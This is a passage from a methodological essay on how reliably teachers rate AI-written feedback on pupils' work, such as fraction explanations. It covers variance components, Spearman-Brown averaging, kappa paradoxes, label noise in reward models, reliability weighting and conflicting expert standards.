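An agreement statistic does not show why teachers differ. For that, researchers split each rating into parts. The score that teacher *j* gives to explanation *i* on occasion *t* is

$$X_{ijt} = \mu + q_i + s_j + g_{ij} + o_{ijt},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $q_i$ is how good similar teachers would find the explanation on average, $s_j$ is the teacher's severity (how strict or lenient she is in general), $g_{ij}$ is her particular reaction to this explanation, and $o_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The table gives invented shares of variance for the fraction product.

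| Source of variation | Example | Share | Does comparing a teacher's own ratings remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Most teachers would find A clearer than B | 24% | No, this is what the team wants to measure |
| Severity | One teacher marks everything a point lower | 20% | Yes |
| Rater by output | One teacher likes A because it has a diagram | 32% | No |
| Occasion | A teacher gives A a 3 on Tuesday and a 4 on Thursday | 20% + 4% | Only the 4%, a strict mood that affects both ratings in a sitting |

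Only 24% of the variance in the raw ratings reflects differences between the explanations. Comparing two ratings by the same teacher in one sitting cancels her severity and mood, which leaves 76% of the variance. The explanations' share of that is 24/76, or 0.32, which the rest of this section rounds to 0.30.

Teachers can differ greatly in how severely they rate. Scholz, Singla and colleagues (2025) had eight German computing teachers rate AI feedback on pupils' programs in *Partnering with AI*. The teachers' average ratings for pedagogical soundness ranged from 3.20 to 4.61 out of 5. The most and least generous teachers rated different random sets of up to 20 responses. Judging by how much individual responses varied, the averages of two such sets would typically differ by only about 0.2, so most of the 1.4-point gap probably came from differences between the teachers.

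Correlations do not show how severe a rater is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI judges that scored essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, yet all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Differences in severity do little harm to preference pairs as long as the same teachers rate both explanations. If a strict teacher rates A and a lenient one rates B, the difference in severity biases the label towards B.

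Comparing a teacher's ratings only with her other ratings does not remove reactions that are particular to her. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), people scoring teachers' written answers were relatively more or less lenient depending on the classroom scenario, at least in one of the two tasks. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* describes a rater who disagreed with a colleague on one criterion in one task, while agreement on total scores held steady. To isolate a teacher's reaction to a single explanation, she has to rate it more than once.

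Generalizability theory is the method for estimating all these parts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies it to people and AI models scoring essays by learners of Chinese. Researchers first estimate each source of variance from a trial set of ratings, then calculate how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters or tasks. A team can therefore plan its panel before paying for the full set.

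### What averaging repairs

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* teachers' ratings when one teacher's rating has reliability $\rho$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.30$, the average of four teachers' ratings has reliability $\rho_k = 1.2/1.9 = 0.63$. Nine teachers give 0.79, so reaching 0.80 takes ten. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, then for any random pair of explanations, the average picks the one most teachers like these would prefer with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{\rho_k})/\pi$.

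| Teachers | Reliability of their average | Pairs with the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.87 | 88% |

Going from one teacher to four removes about a third of the wrong labels. Adding six more removes a third of those that remain, at more than twice the cost.

The formula assumes that the teachers' errors are independent, so that one teacher's mistake about an explanation doesn't help predict another's. This assumption fails when teachers confer or share a habit, such as giving extra credit for length. Averaging the ratings of four teachers who share a habit doesn't remove its effect.

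Extra ratings from the same four teachers would also improve reliability only up to a limit. If they rated every explanation many times, their occasional errors would average out, but their particular reactions would not. With the shares in the table, reliability would level off at 24/(24 + 32/4) = 0.75. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a similar result for reward models, in which part of the error bound remains when the number of raters is fixed, however many examples each one provides. A department that only wants to match its own four teachers can ignore this limit, since their reactions are part of the target.

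Reliability calculated over all 600 explanations can also overstate how reliably teachers compare two explanations for the same prompt. Some explanations score well because the pupil's error was easy to explain. This variation raises the overall figure, but pairing within a prompt removes it. If it made up half of the output variance, the single-teacher figure would fall from 0.30 to about 0.18 and the four-teacher figure from 0.63 to 0.46. The effect could be much smaller. In the essay data of *LLM Judges as Raters*, prompts accounted for only about 5% of the combined variance from essays and prompts. A team can check by calculating reliability on the differences within its own pairs.

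### Four English teachers and 581 comments

Coyne and colleagues provide one of the fuller sets of figures on how much teachers agree when rating AI-written content. They hired four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience teaching English as a foreign language, to rate 581 comments on language errors in students' essays. Three systems wrote the comments. One filled in fixed templates, and the other two used GPT-4o.

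| Criterion | Alpha | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| The correction is valid | 0.70 | 92–98% pass |
| The comment is factually correct | 0.65 | 92–96% pass |
| It explains what is wrong and why | 0.61 | 98–99% pass with GPT-4o, 28% with templates |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 0.45 | 4.4–4.5 with GPT-4o, 3.1 with templates |
| It is relevant to the error | 0.30 | 99–100% pass |
| It is comprehensible | 0.04 | 91–98% pass |
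| It tells the student what to do | −0.004 | 99–100% pass |

(The results are averages for each system on the half of the sample that the researchers balanced across systems and students' levels. The alphas cover all 581 comments.)

Agreement was moderately good on factual correctness and on whether an explanation was present. Overall quality, the rating closest to what a product team would collect, had an alpha of 0.45. That is roughly the reliability of one teacher's rating, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of four teachers' ratings would have a reliability of 0.77. This looks better than the 0.63 in the worked example.

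The figure probably overstates how well the panel agrees, because the template comments were plainly worse. Any group of competent teachers would agree on that, which raises alpha. A team tuning a generator compares two explanations from the same model, which usually differ far less. The alpha of 0.61 for explaining what is wrong depends even more on the templates, since nearly all the GPT-4o comments passed.

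Reliability can therefore fall as a generator improves, even if the teachers rate exactly as before. After a successful round of tuning, fewer explanations are obviously bad, so they differ less in quality and the same four teachers' errors make up more of the variance in ratings. A reliability of 0.63 measured in the first round may not hold in the third.

The student's level of English, which the teachers could see, is a more interesting cause of the 0.04 figure for comprehensibility than the high pass rate. Agreement was −0.18 for elementary students, 0.17 for lower-intermediate and 0.39 for upper-intermediate. Perhaps the teachers had different ideas of what an elementary student can read. The reasons that some of them gave for standing by their ratings are only weak evidence of this, because people can justify choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowd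 workers choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it and asked why. The workers missed 91% of the swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted only the response they had rejected. Teachers have more at stake than crowd workers, so they might catch more of the swaps.

### When almost everything passes

Alpha and kappa can fall near zero even when teachers nearly always give the same verdict. Suppose two teachers each judge whether 100 explanations are clear, and each rejects two. If they reject different ones, they agree on 96%. Chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. If they had rejected one explanation in common, agreement would be 98% and kappa 0.49, so a single explanation can move kappa by about half its usual range. In Coyne and colleagues' study, the teachers marked no more than two comments in a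 batch as failing to say what to do, and they seldom marked the same ones.

Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1 in such cases, because its estimate of chance agreement shrinks when nearly all the verdicts fall in one category. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026) reports both kappa and AC1 for science teachers who judged AI-written physics questions. Two teachers agreed on whether pupils could answer the question in 74% of 90 cases. Kappa was 0.11, which would make the agreement nearly useless, while AC1 was 0.64, which would make it substantial. These values imply that chance agreement was estimated at about 71% for kappa and only 28% for AC1.

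Kappa is more useful than the 74% here for preference data. The published figures imply that both teachers rejected about four questions, while exactly one of them rejected another 23. They agreed that most questions were fine, but agreed little on which ones were not. A team that wants to know whether its questions are acceptable can be reassured by the 74%, but a reward model has to learn which question is worse, and these ratings contain little information about that.

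Very high ratings can also make experts look more unanimous than they are. Siddiqui, Olszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach*, had ten spelling specialists rate the steps of AI-written spelling lessons, with five specialists for each lesson. The system's reasoning averaged 4.90 out of 5, with perfect agreement on 74.7% of steps. Its choice of teaching action averaged 4.32, with perfect agreement on 26.7%. The researchers conclude that experts agree on principles and differ on methods. The specialists' comments support this, since they disagreed about what to teach first and how deeply to explain it. But if 94% of the ratings for reasoning were 5s, five specialists giving 5s at random at that rate would all give a step a 5 73% of the time. We can therefore infer from the 74.7% that the specialists liked the reasoning, but almost nothing about whether they could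 agree on a bad example.

### What training does to raters

Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, got much higher agreement from two experienced maths tutors. The tutors rated sample lessons together over several sessions until they applied the 17 criteria similarly enough. They then independently rated 15 AI-written lessons meant for training new tutors and reached a kappa of 0.72.

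The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 0.72 and Coyne and colleagues' 0.45 to training. Lin and colleagues used two raters and yes-or-no criteria, some of them easy to check, such as whether the references were real. If they pooled all 17 criteria to calculate kappa, that would have raised it, because both tutors would know that nearly every lesson has the right structure and almost none has real references. No one measured the tutors' agreement before the training, either.

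Even a clear rise in agreement wouldn't show that the tutors had become better judges. Thomas and colleagues give the example of observers who define engagement as raising a hand, and so agree almost perfectly but all miss the quiet pupils who are paying attention. They also warn that discussing ratings until raters reach an agreement threshold can remove legitimate disagreement from the data. Agreement can also rise without any training. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), people choosing the best AI output for an educational task reached an alpha of 0.40 on their own and 0.49 when they could see automatic quality scores. The scores may have helped them notice real differences, or may just have given everyone the same shortcut.

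The difference matters because averaging does not remove errors that the teachers share. In the worked example, 30% of the variance in one teacher's comparisons reflects quality and 70% is independent error. Suppose training the teachers leaves the total error unchanged but makes half of it common to all four, for instance because the trainer likes diagrams. Two teachers' ratings now correlate at 0.65, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.88 for the average of four. But only 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35 + 0.35/4) = 41% of the variance in that average reflects quality, down from 63% before the training. The panel therefore picks the right winner less often, even though its ratings look far more reliable.

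In better cases than this one, training can reduce the total error. Teachers who learn to work through the arithmetic before scoring it will catch more mistakes, and they will agree more because they are right more often. There is a good case for training teachers on criteria with a checkable answer. For judgements such as when to reveal a solution, a team would need to compare trained and untrained teachers' ratings with an outside measure, such as what pupils can do afterwards. None of these studies made that comparison.

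### What wrong labels do to a reward model

With four teachers at a single-rater reliability of 0.30, about 21% of the preference pairs would name the wrong winner. Random errors at this rate weaken a reward model's preferences without reversing them. If a judge would truly pick explanation A with probability *p* and a fraction *e* of labels are flipped, the model learns

$$p' = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

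If the true preference for A is 73% and 20% of labels are flipped, the measured preference falls to 64% and the reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57. A still comes out ahead, as it will whenever fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

Experiments broadly match this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept nearly all their accuracy until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while their confidence drifted towards 50%. Wu measured the loss of confidence in two reward models by the average reward gap, which halved with 16% of labels flipped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a team that monitors only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Noise also made the smaller model favour longer responses. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them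 flipped.

Noise in the ratings also lowers the generator's performance. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), ten extra percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points while noise was below 30%. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning on data with 45% wrong labels still helped somewhat, and only completely random labels made the generator worse.

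Severity does much less damage than random error, even to reward models trained on ratings instead of pairs. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shifted the ratings systematically, average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% without noise. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered it to 76%.

Teachers' mistakes fall mostly on close pairs. Wu found that flipping the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The experiment exaggerates the danger for a teacher panel, because Wu flipped all of the closest pairs, and teachers who were guessing would get about half of them right.

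A more serious problem is that these experiments used general-purpose data sets with thousands of comparisons or more, where random errors largely cancel. As a rough rule, *N* labels with a random error rate *e* carry as much information as $N(1-2e)^2$ correct ones. The 300 pairs from the fraction product, with 21% of them wrong, would be worth about 100 correct pairs. So reassuring results about 30% noise may not hold for four teachers.

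### Giving more weight to reliable teachers

Ordinary preference pairs don't record how decisively the winner won. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives the most weight in training to the pairs where reliable raters agree.

The method assumes that each pair has one true but unobserved answer: A is better, B is better, or they tie. For each rater it estimates a table of probabilities, such as how often she votes for B when A is truly better. It works out the most probable answer for each pair from the current tables, then updates each rater's table from those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability is her average probability of giving the true answer.

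Pairs whose most probable answer is a tie drop out. Each remaining pair gets a weight based on how evenly the votes split, with reliable raters' votes counting for more:

$$w = \tfrac12\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}+1\right).$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With equally reliable raters and $\lambda = 1$, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by the pair's weight, so the unanimous pair counts 1.7 times as much as the 3–2 pair.

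Huang and colleagues tested this on general chat data with several ratings per pair. For a Llama model tuned with DPO, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on one automatic benchmark and from 43.7% to 46.6% on another. Most results for other models and tuning methods also improved, but a few fell slightly. The weights alone gave win rates of 35.8% and 42.5%, about the same as ordinary DPO, while the reliability estimates alone gave 37.5% and 45.4%. Most of the gain seems to have come from changing the labels and discarding doubtful pairs, since the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%.

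A panel of four could use the same calculation, but there is little evidence to support doing so. The main data set had 227 raters, and the method gave unstable scores to those who had rated few pairs. The other data set had only six raters but didn't record who they were, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record in place of the rater's identity. If 29% of the fraction product's 300 pairs became ties, about 213 would remain.

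The assumption of one true answer is a bigger worry. The method has no outside check, so it treats raters as reliable when their votes fit the pattern of the others'. If three teachers like worked solutions and the fourth likes guiding questions, the method will tend to score the fourth as unreliable, whether she is careless, holds a different standard or is the only one who is right about what helps pupils. Reliability weighting makes sense for catching slips in arithmetic, but for choices about how to teach, it mostly gives the majority more weight.

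### More teachers per explanation or more explanations

The four teachers have time for 2,400 ratings. They can all rate the same 300 pairs, or each can rate a different 300, which gives 1,200 pairs with one judgement each. A single teacher picks the wrong winner 32% of the time, against 21% for the average of four. By the rough rule above, the 1,200 singly rated pairs are worth about 160 correct ones, and the 300 shared pairs about 100. Giving each teacher different pairs is therefore better, though single teachers' scores tie more often, which narrows the lead.

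The closest experimental result supports the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of ratings when ranking AI systems. Rating *n* documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This support is only indirect, because ranking a few systems is easier than training a reward model.

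More pairs help only if they are informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. And if each of the four teachers still supplies a quarter of the labels, their particular tastes stay in the data however many explanations they rate. If a team can recruit more people, having twelve teachers rate 100 pairs each would reduce the error from individual tastes for the same total rating time.

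If only one teacher rates each item, the team can't calculate alpha, estimate anyone's reliability or tell a split panel from a unanimous one. Uçar and colleagues used a sensible compromise in which three teachers divided 300 questions between them and a fourth independently rated 90 of the same questions. In the fraction product, all four teachers could rate the same 60 pairs, which takes 480 ratings. The remaining 1,920 ratings would cover 960 more pairs.

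## When teachers apply different standards

Averaging several teachers' ratings works well if they share an idea of what a good explanation is but apply it imperfectly. If their ideas differ, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of how common each view is.

### Two teachers who explain and two who ask

Suppose two of the four teachers want the fraction product to explain errors directly. For the pupil who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, they like "Halves and thirds are different sizes, so change both to sixths first." The other two want a guiding question, such as "Is 2/5 more or less than the 1/2 you started with?" The generator writes good and clumsy versions of both kinds of feedback. Sometimes it asks the question and then answers it in the next sentence.

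| Explanation | Teachers 1 and 2 | Teachers 3 and 4 | Average | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good direct explanation | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 62.5% |
| Good guiding question | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 62.5% |
| Question with its answer | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Clumsy direct explanation | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Clumsy guiding question | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 25% |

The blend again has the highest average, although no teacher ranks it first. The last column gives the results if the team ignores the size of the ratings and has each teacher vote on every pair. The blend still wins because every teacher ranks it second, while two teachers rank each of the good pure versions fourth.

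An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people choose by different standards, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks outputs by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the consequence as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. A team may want that, but a pupil who sees the answer in the next sentence has little reason to think about the question, so the blend may lose most of what the second pair of teachers valued.

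If the generator never writes the blend, training favours the style that more teachers prefer. Suppose a fifth teacher joins and prefers direct explanations. Averaging now labels the direct explanation as the winner of every well-written pair, just as it would if all five agreed. Entering the votes separately keeps the split in the data, as a reward gap of log(3/2), or about 0.41, but tuning then magnifies it. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a generator that started out equally likely to explain or ask becomes 58 times as likely to explain, so about 98% of its output follows the preference of 60% of the teachers. The result would be similar if one of the original four teachers were absent.

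Reward models may not preserve even the small gap. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared the rewards that several models gave to the two responses in a pair. The difference in reward was about as large when human raters disagreed about the pair as when they agreed, even after the models were trained on every rater's label. A team that looks only at the reward would therefore have little sign that its teachers disagreed.

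### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The most detailed evidence that experts hold different standards comes from mental health rather than teaching. Jafari and colleagues wrote messages in which imaginary users described symptoms of varying severity, and collected 90 responses from each of four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote each one.

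| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean rating from A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.22 | −0.203 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.37 | −0.014 | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.41 | −0.001 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.43 | 0.067 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.44 | −0.024 | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 |
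| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.51 | 0.062 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.53 | 0.131 | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.209 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |

Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings was moderately reliable at best. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on responses about ADHD.

The three frameworks from the interviews fit much of this pattern. Psychiatrist A, who put safety first, generally passed responses that avoided active harm, even if they did little therapeutic good. B, who cared most about help-seeking, failed responses that were safe but cold. C, who stressed cultural context, wanted the AI to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

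C's ratings for boundaries follow C's rule too regularly to be the result of carelessness. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. A, who thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, gave a 4 to 170 responses, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

The ICC for boundaries is low but positive, so the psychiatrists' orderings agreed slightly. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but the figures don't support this. Alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If one rater gave every response a 4, another a 3 and the third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5. Assuming that alpha used squared differences, the published means, ICC and alpha imply that removing differences in strictness would raise the single-rater reliability from 0.09 to roughly 0.3.

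Preference pairs remove differences in strictness, but here they would also remove most of C's standard. C gave nearly everything a 2, so C would have no preference on about 85% of randomly chosen pairs, and A and B would decide the winners of those pairs. A teacher who thinks almost every explanation gives away too much would lose her influence in the same way. The team would see ties from her and might conclude that she was indifferent.

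C apparently found the responses safer than the others did, because C gave high scores on the two harm factors and a 5 in the printed rubric means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues read these scores the opposite way, as evidence that C saw more danger, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. This part of their case for coherent frameworks therefore looks weaker than they suggest, though the evidence on boundaries is unaffected.

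A panel of teachers might well agree more than the psychiatrists in the study did. The researchers chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical orientations, whereas four teachers from one department share a curriculum and probably many habits. The psychiatrists disagreed most sharply about what an AI owes a distressed person, a question that an explanation of fractions hardly raises. Teachers can also settle some disputes by testing pupils.

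### Nine experts and a model that imitates them

If each expert applies a consistent standard, a model should be able to learn it from that expert's ratings. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to make Llama 3.1 8B predict each expert's exact scores for business proposals. The experts were three language-technology researchers and six IT practitioners. An AI system had written the proposals from patents, and the experts scored them for qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

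With no information about the expert, the model matched between 2% and 34% of the scores, depending on the expert. The researchers also tried putting a few of the expert's ratings in the prompt, fine-tuning on them, and model editing, which makes small targeted changes to the weights. With the best method for each expert, the model matched between 23% and 46% of the scores. Some of this variation may reflect how strictly the experts scored rather than what standards they applied. A 2% match is worse than random guessing on any short scale, so the model and that expert were probably using different parts of the scale.

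The experts had also written down their criteria. When the researchers added these to the information used for model editing, the match fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Lin, Hirota and colleagues suggest that expert judgement is partly tacit, and that the criteria may have been rationalisations, because the experts wrote them after scoring the proposals. Another possible explanation is that the editing method, which people mainly use to change facts, works poorly with long descriptions. The test sets averaged about 49 proposals per expert, so the falls of two or three percentage points could be due to chance, but the 13-point fall for one expert is less likely to be.

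The match also depended on what the experts were scoring. Averaged over experts and rounds of editing, it was 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. The researchers attribute such gaps to whether the proposal itself contains the evidence for a score. Market size, at 34%, doesn't fit this explanation well, since judging it surely takes outside knowledge. For teachers, the study suggests that a team needs to check a teacher's written standard against her actual ratings before training anything on it.

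### What teachers disagree about

Teachers' comments on AI-written material show similar differences, on a smaller scale. The spelling specialists in Siddiqui and colleagues' study disagreed about sequencing, for example whether a lesson should cover the parts of a word before the links between its letters and sounds. They also disagreed about how much depth suits an age group and about terminology, such as whether to say "vowel digraph" or "vowel team". A school can settle terminology by picking a term, but sequencing is harder to settle because each order reflects a belief about how children learn to spell.

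Scholz and colleagues found two main sources of disagreement among their computing teachers. One teacher considered the term "stack overflow" too advanced for pupils, but another did not. Some thought a hint that revealed a missing calculation was helpful, while others thought it too specific. The second disagreement resembles the one over whether to explain or ask.

*Judging the Judges* gives a closer example. In a science lesson for eight- and nine-year-olds, pupils build sculptures that balance on a point and work out what makes them stable. One science education expert rated the lesson 3 on a scale from 0 to 3 because pupils predict, test and revise their ideas. The other rated it 1 because nothing prompts pupils to use ideas such as force, and thought the lesson might become "more of an arts-and-crafts exercise than a science investigation". The researchers picked this case to illustrate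 a divide, so it doesn't show how common such divides are. But the two experts did agree less on physical science (a kappa of about 0.29) than on earth science (0.49) or life science (0.47).

Larger-scale evidence comes from classroom observation, where trained raters score teachers at work. *Rater calibration when observational assessment occurs at large scale* examined 2,093 people trained to use an observation tool called CLASS in American preschools, and looked for predictors of accuracy among 704 of them. A summary from Virginia Tech reports that raters scored closer to the official standard if their beliefs about teaching matched the ideas behind the tool. Beliefs therefore affected ratings even after training on a shared standard. Recruiting raters who already hold matching beliefs would improve agreement but exclude other views from the panel.

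### Vague rubrics, missing context and too little practice

Measurement problems could plausibly explain much of this evidence. The psychiatrists' rubric for boundaries combined two things in one score. A 2 meant the response had no disclaimer and also strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A response that recommended care, had no disclaimer and made no diagnosis fits neither description. Psychiatrist A could reasonably give it a 4 for the recommendation, and Psychiatrist C a 2 for the missing disclaimer. If the rubric had asked two separate questions, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed almost perfectly on whether a disclaimer was present. They would still have disagreed about how much it mattered, but the team would have known what the disagreement was about.

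Raters can also seem to disagree on principle when they are only filling in missing context differently. Psychiatrist B said that raters had to imagine who was receiving each response, and might imagine different people. One of Scholz and colleagues' teachers said of a piece of feedback, "It totally depends on where you are in your lesson." In the fraction product, the two teachers who explain may be picturing a pupil who has never seen unlike denominators, and the two who ask may be picturing one who learned the method last month and forgot it. If the rating form described the pupil, all four might choose the explanation for the first pupil and the question for the second.

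The remaining reply is that raters who disagree need more practice. The psychiatrists had only one practice session, whereas the two maths tutors who rated lessons for Lin, Rao and colleagues had several and settled their remaining differences in discussion with a third reviewer. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments* argues that observation scores need an explicit standard, so that they reflect one consistent view of good teaching rather than each rater's own. This is sound advice for measurement, but someone still has to choose that view. Training can get four teachers to apply the rule "ask before explaining" consistently without giving any of them a reason to agree with it.

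### Telling a standard from an error

Teachers can re-rate the same explanations a month later, without seeing their earlier scores, to help show whether they apply different standards or rate inconsistently. Using the variance shares from the worked example, and setting aside severity and mood, a teacher's new ratings would correlate with her old ones at (24 + 32)/76 = 0.74, but with a colleague's at only 24/76 = 0.32. If the teachers' particular reactions were occasional error too, both correlations would be 0.32. Re-rating 60 explanations takes each teacher two hours and is enough to tell 0.74 from 0.32.

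A gap between the two correlations shows that teachers' reactions are stable, but not that they are principled, since a teacher might consistently favour diagrams or misread the rating form. The next step is to clarify the form, add the missing facts about the pupil, and have the teachers discuss some examples. The teachers then rate a new set privately, because some may have agreed during the discussion out of politeness. If their ratings converge, the original disagreement was mostly a measurement problem.

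If the teachers don't converge, the team can check whether each one follows a rule. It could write 30 pairs in which one version explains, the other asks a question, and nothing else differs. A teacher who picks the question in 27 pairs has a standard that would predict her next choice. If she picks it in only 16, she doesn't have such a standard, at least on this point, even if she describes one in an interview.

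None of these studies carried out the whole test, but Lin, Hirota and colleagues came closest. They had experts re-rate some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. They don't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages suggest it could be as few as eight. They also don't compare these changes with the differences between experts on the same proposals. So teachers plausibly hold different standards, and probably do on questions such as when to reveal an answer, but nobody has measured how much of their disagreement this explains.

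### What a team can do with two standards

If the test reveals two standards, the team has four options. Their drawbacks depend on how closely teachers who share a standard agree. Suppose ratings correlate at 0.5 between teachers who share a standard and at 0.2 between those who don't. This keeps the average correlation at 0.30, the figure used in the earlier estimates for a panel of four.

**Choosing one standard openly** takes the least of teachers' time. The head of department might decide that the product will ask before it explains, and the company would tell schools this. Only the two teachers who hold that standard need to rate, which saves 40 hours of teachers' time. Their average would identify the explanation that their side prefers 80% of the time, about as often as all four teachers' average identifies the panel's preference (79%). Teachers who work the other way would get a product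 that doesn't suit them. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers at least disclose whose perspective shaped a system, which costs nothing.

**Training one model per standard** uses all 2,400 ratings. Each model trains on 300 pairs, with two teachers' ratings for each pair. By the earlier rule of thumb, these would be worth about 110 correct pairs per model, compared with 100 for the single model trained on everyone's ratings. The advantage disappears if the two teachers on each side agree no more with each other than with the rest. They then pick the right winner 74% of the time, and their 300 pairs are worth only about 70. The team must also tune, test and maintain two models, and with only two teachers per model, it can't easily tell a standard from a taste that both happen to share. Lin, Hirota and colleagues' results suggest that some standards will also be much harder to learn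 than others.

**Keeping the distribution of ratings** means training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each explanation instead of a single number, as *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes. The team could send explanations with a wide range to a person for review, or leave them out of tuning. Jafari and colleagues favour using disagreement as a warning in this way, and also suggest that experts declare their framework before they rate, so that each score is labelled with it. Keeping the distribution needs no extra ratings, but four ratings say little about the distribution for any one explanation. If 80% of teachers preferred A, a panel of four would still split two against two 15% of the time. If teachers were evenly divided, the panel would be unanimous 12.5% of the time. Patterns across all 300 pairs are more reliable. A distribution also doesn't determine what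 the product should show the pupil.

**Letting the teacher who uses the product choose** avoids that difficulty. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) argues for stating the context of a preference explicitly instead of leaving it hidden in pooled data. The fraction product could let teachers choose "explain" or "ask first" and include that choice in every prompt. All four teachers on the panel could then rate both kinds of output, because they would compare guiding questions only with each other, and a teacher who seldom uses guiding questions can often still recognise a good one. Similarly, *Judging the Judges* proposes that users switch between AI evaluators with different outlooks, and Scholz and colleagues call for feedback that teachers can configure.

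The existing 2,400 ratings would give the team 150 pairs for each setting. Keeping 300 pairs for each would double the work to 40 hours per teacher, though the generator could probably learn some things, such as correct arithmetic, from both sets. Many users would keep the default setting, so the team would still be choosing a standard for them.

When the disagreement is easy to name, such as whether to explain or ask, a setting is probably the best of the four options. It works less well for standards that teachers can't put into words, and a product with a dozen settings would be tiresome to use. Offering a setting also treats the two styles as equally legitimate. If pupils learn noticeably less from one of them, a teacher who selects it is making a mistake, and the product will make it easier for her to teach that way.

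## Whether higher-rated content teaches better

Teachers could agree perfectly and still prefer explanations that pupils learn little from. Few researchers have collected both expert ratings and learning results for the same AI-written material. Their results suggest that experts can tell which material contains mistakes, but it is much less clear whether they can tell which of two sound explanations will teach a pupil more.

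### What a teacher can't see on the page

A teacher who rates an explanation of why 1/2 + 1/3 isn't 2/5 already knows how to add fractions. In two minutes she can check the arithmetic, wording and layout. She can't watch a pupil read it or find out what he can do a week later, so she has to guess at both. Nobody tells her when she guesses wrong, so her guesses are hard to improve.

Polish is easy to see, but it may hinder learning, because a complete explanation leaves the pupil nothing to work out. Ai2, an American AI research institute, points out that developers train language models to be helpful, and that a helpful assistant tends to do the hard part for the student. This can cut short productive struggle, the effortful problem-solving that education researchers associate with stronger understanding. An explanation that leaves one step for the pupil may look unfinished to a teacher who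 sees it beside a polished one.

Students may also never read the explanation. In the English course that Coyne and colleagues studied, about half the students never opened the tab with the grammar feedback. Students viewed 13% of the comments the systems wrote (19,470 of 144,790). The four teachers rated the text of the comments, so their ratings could not reflect whether anyone would open them.

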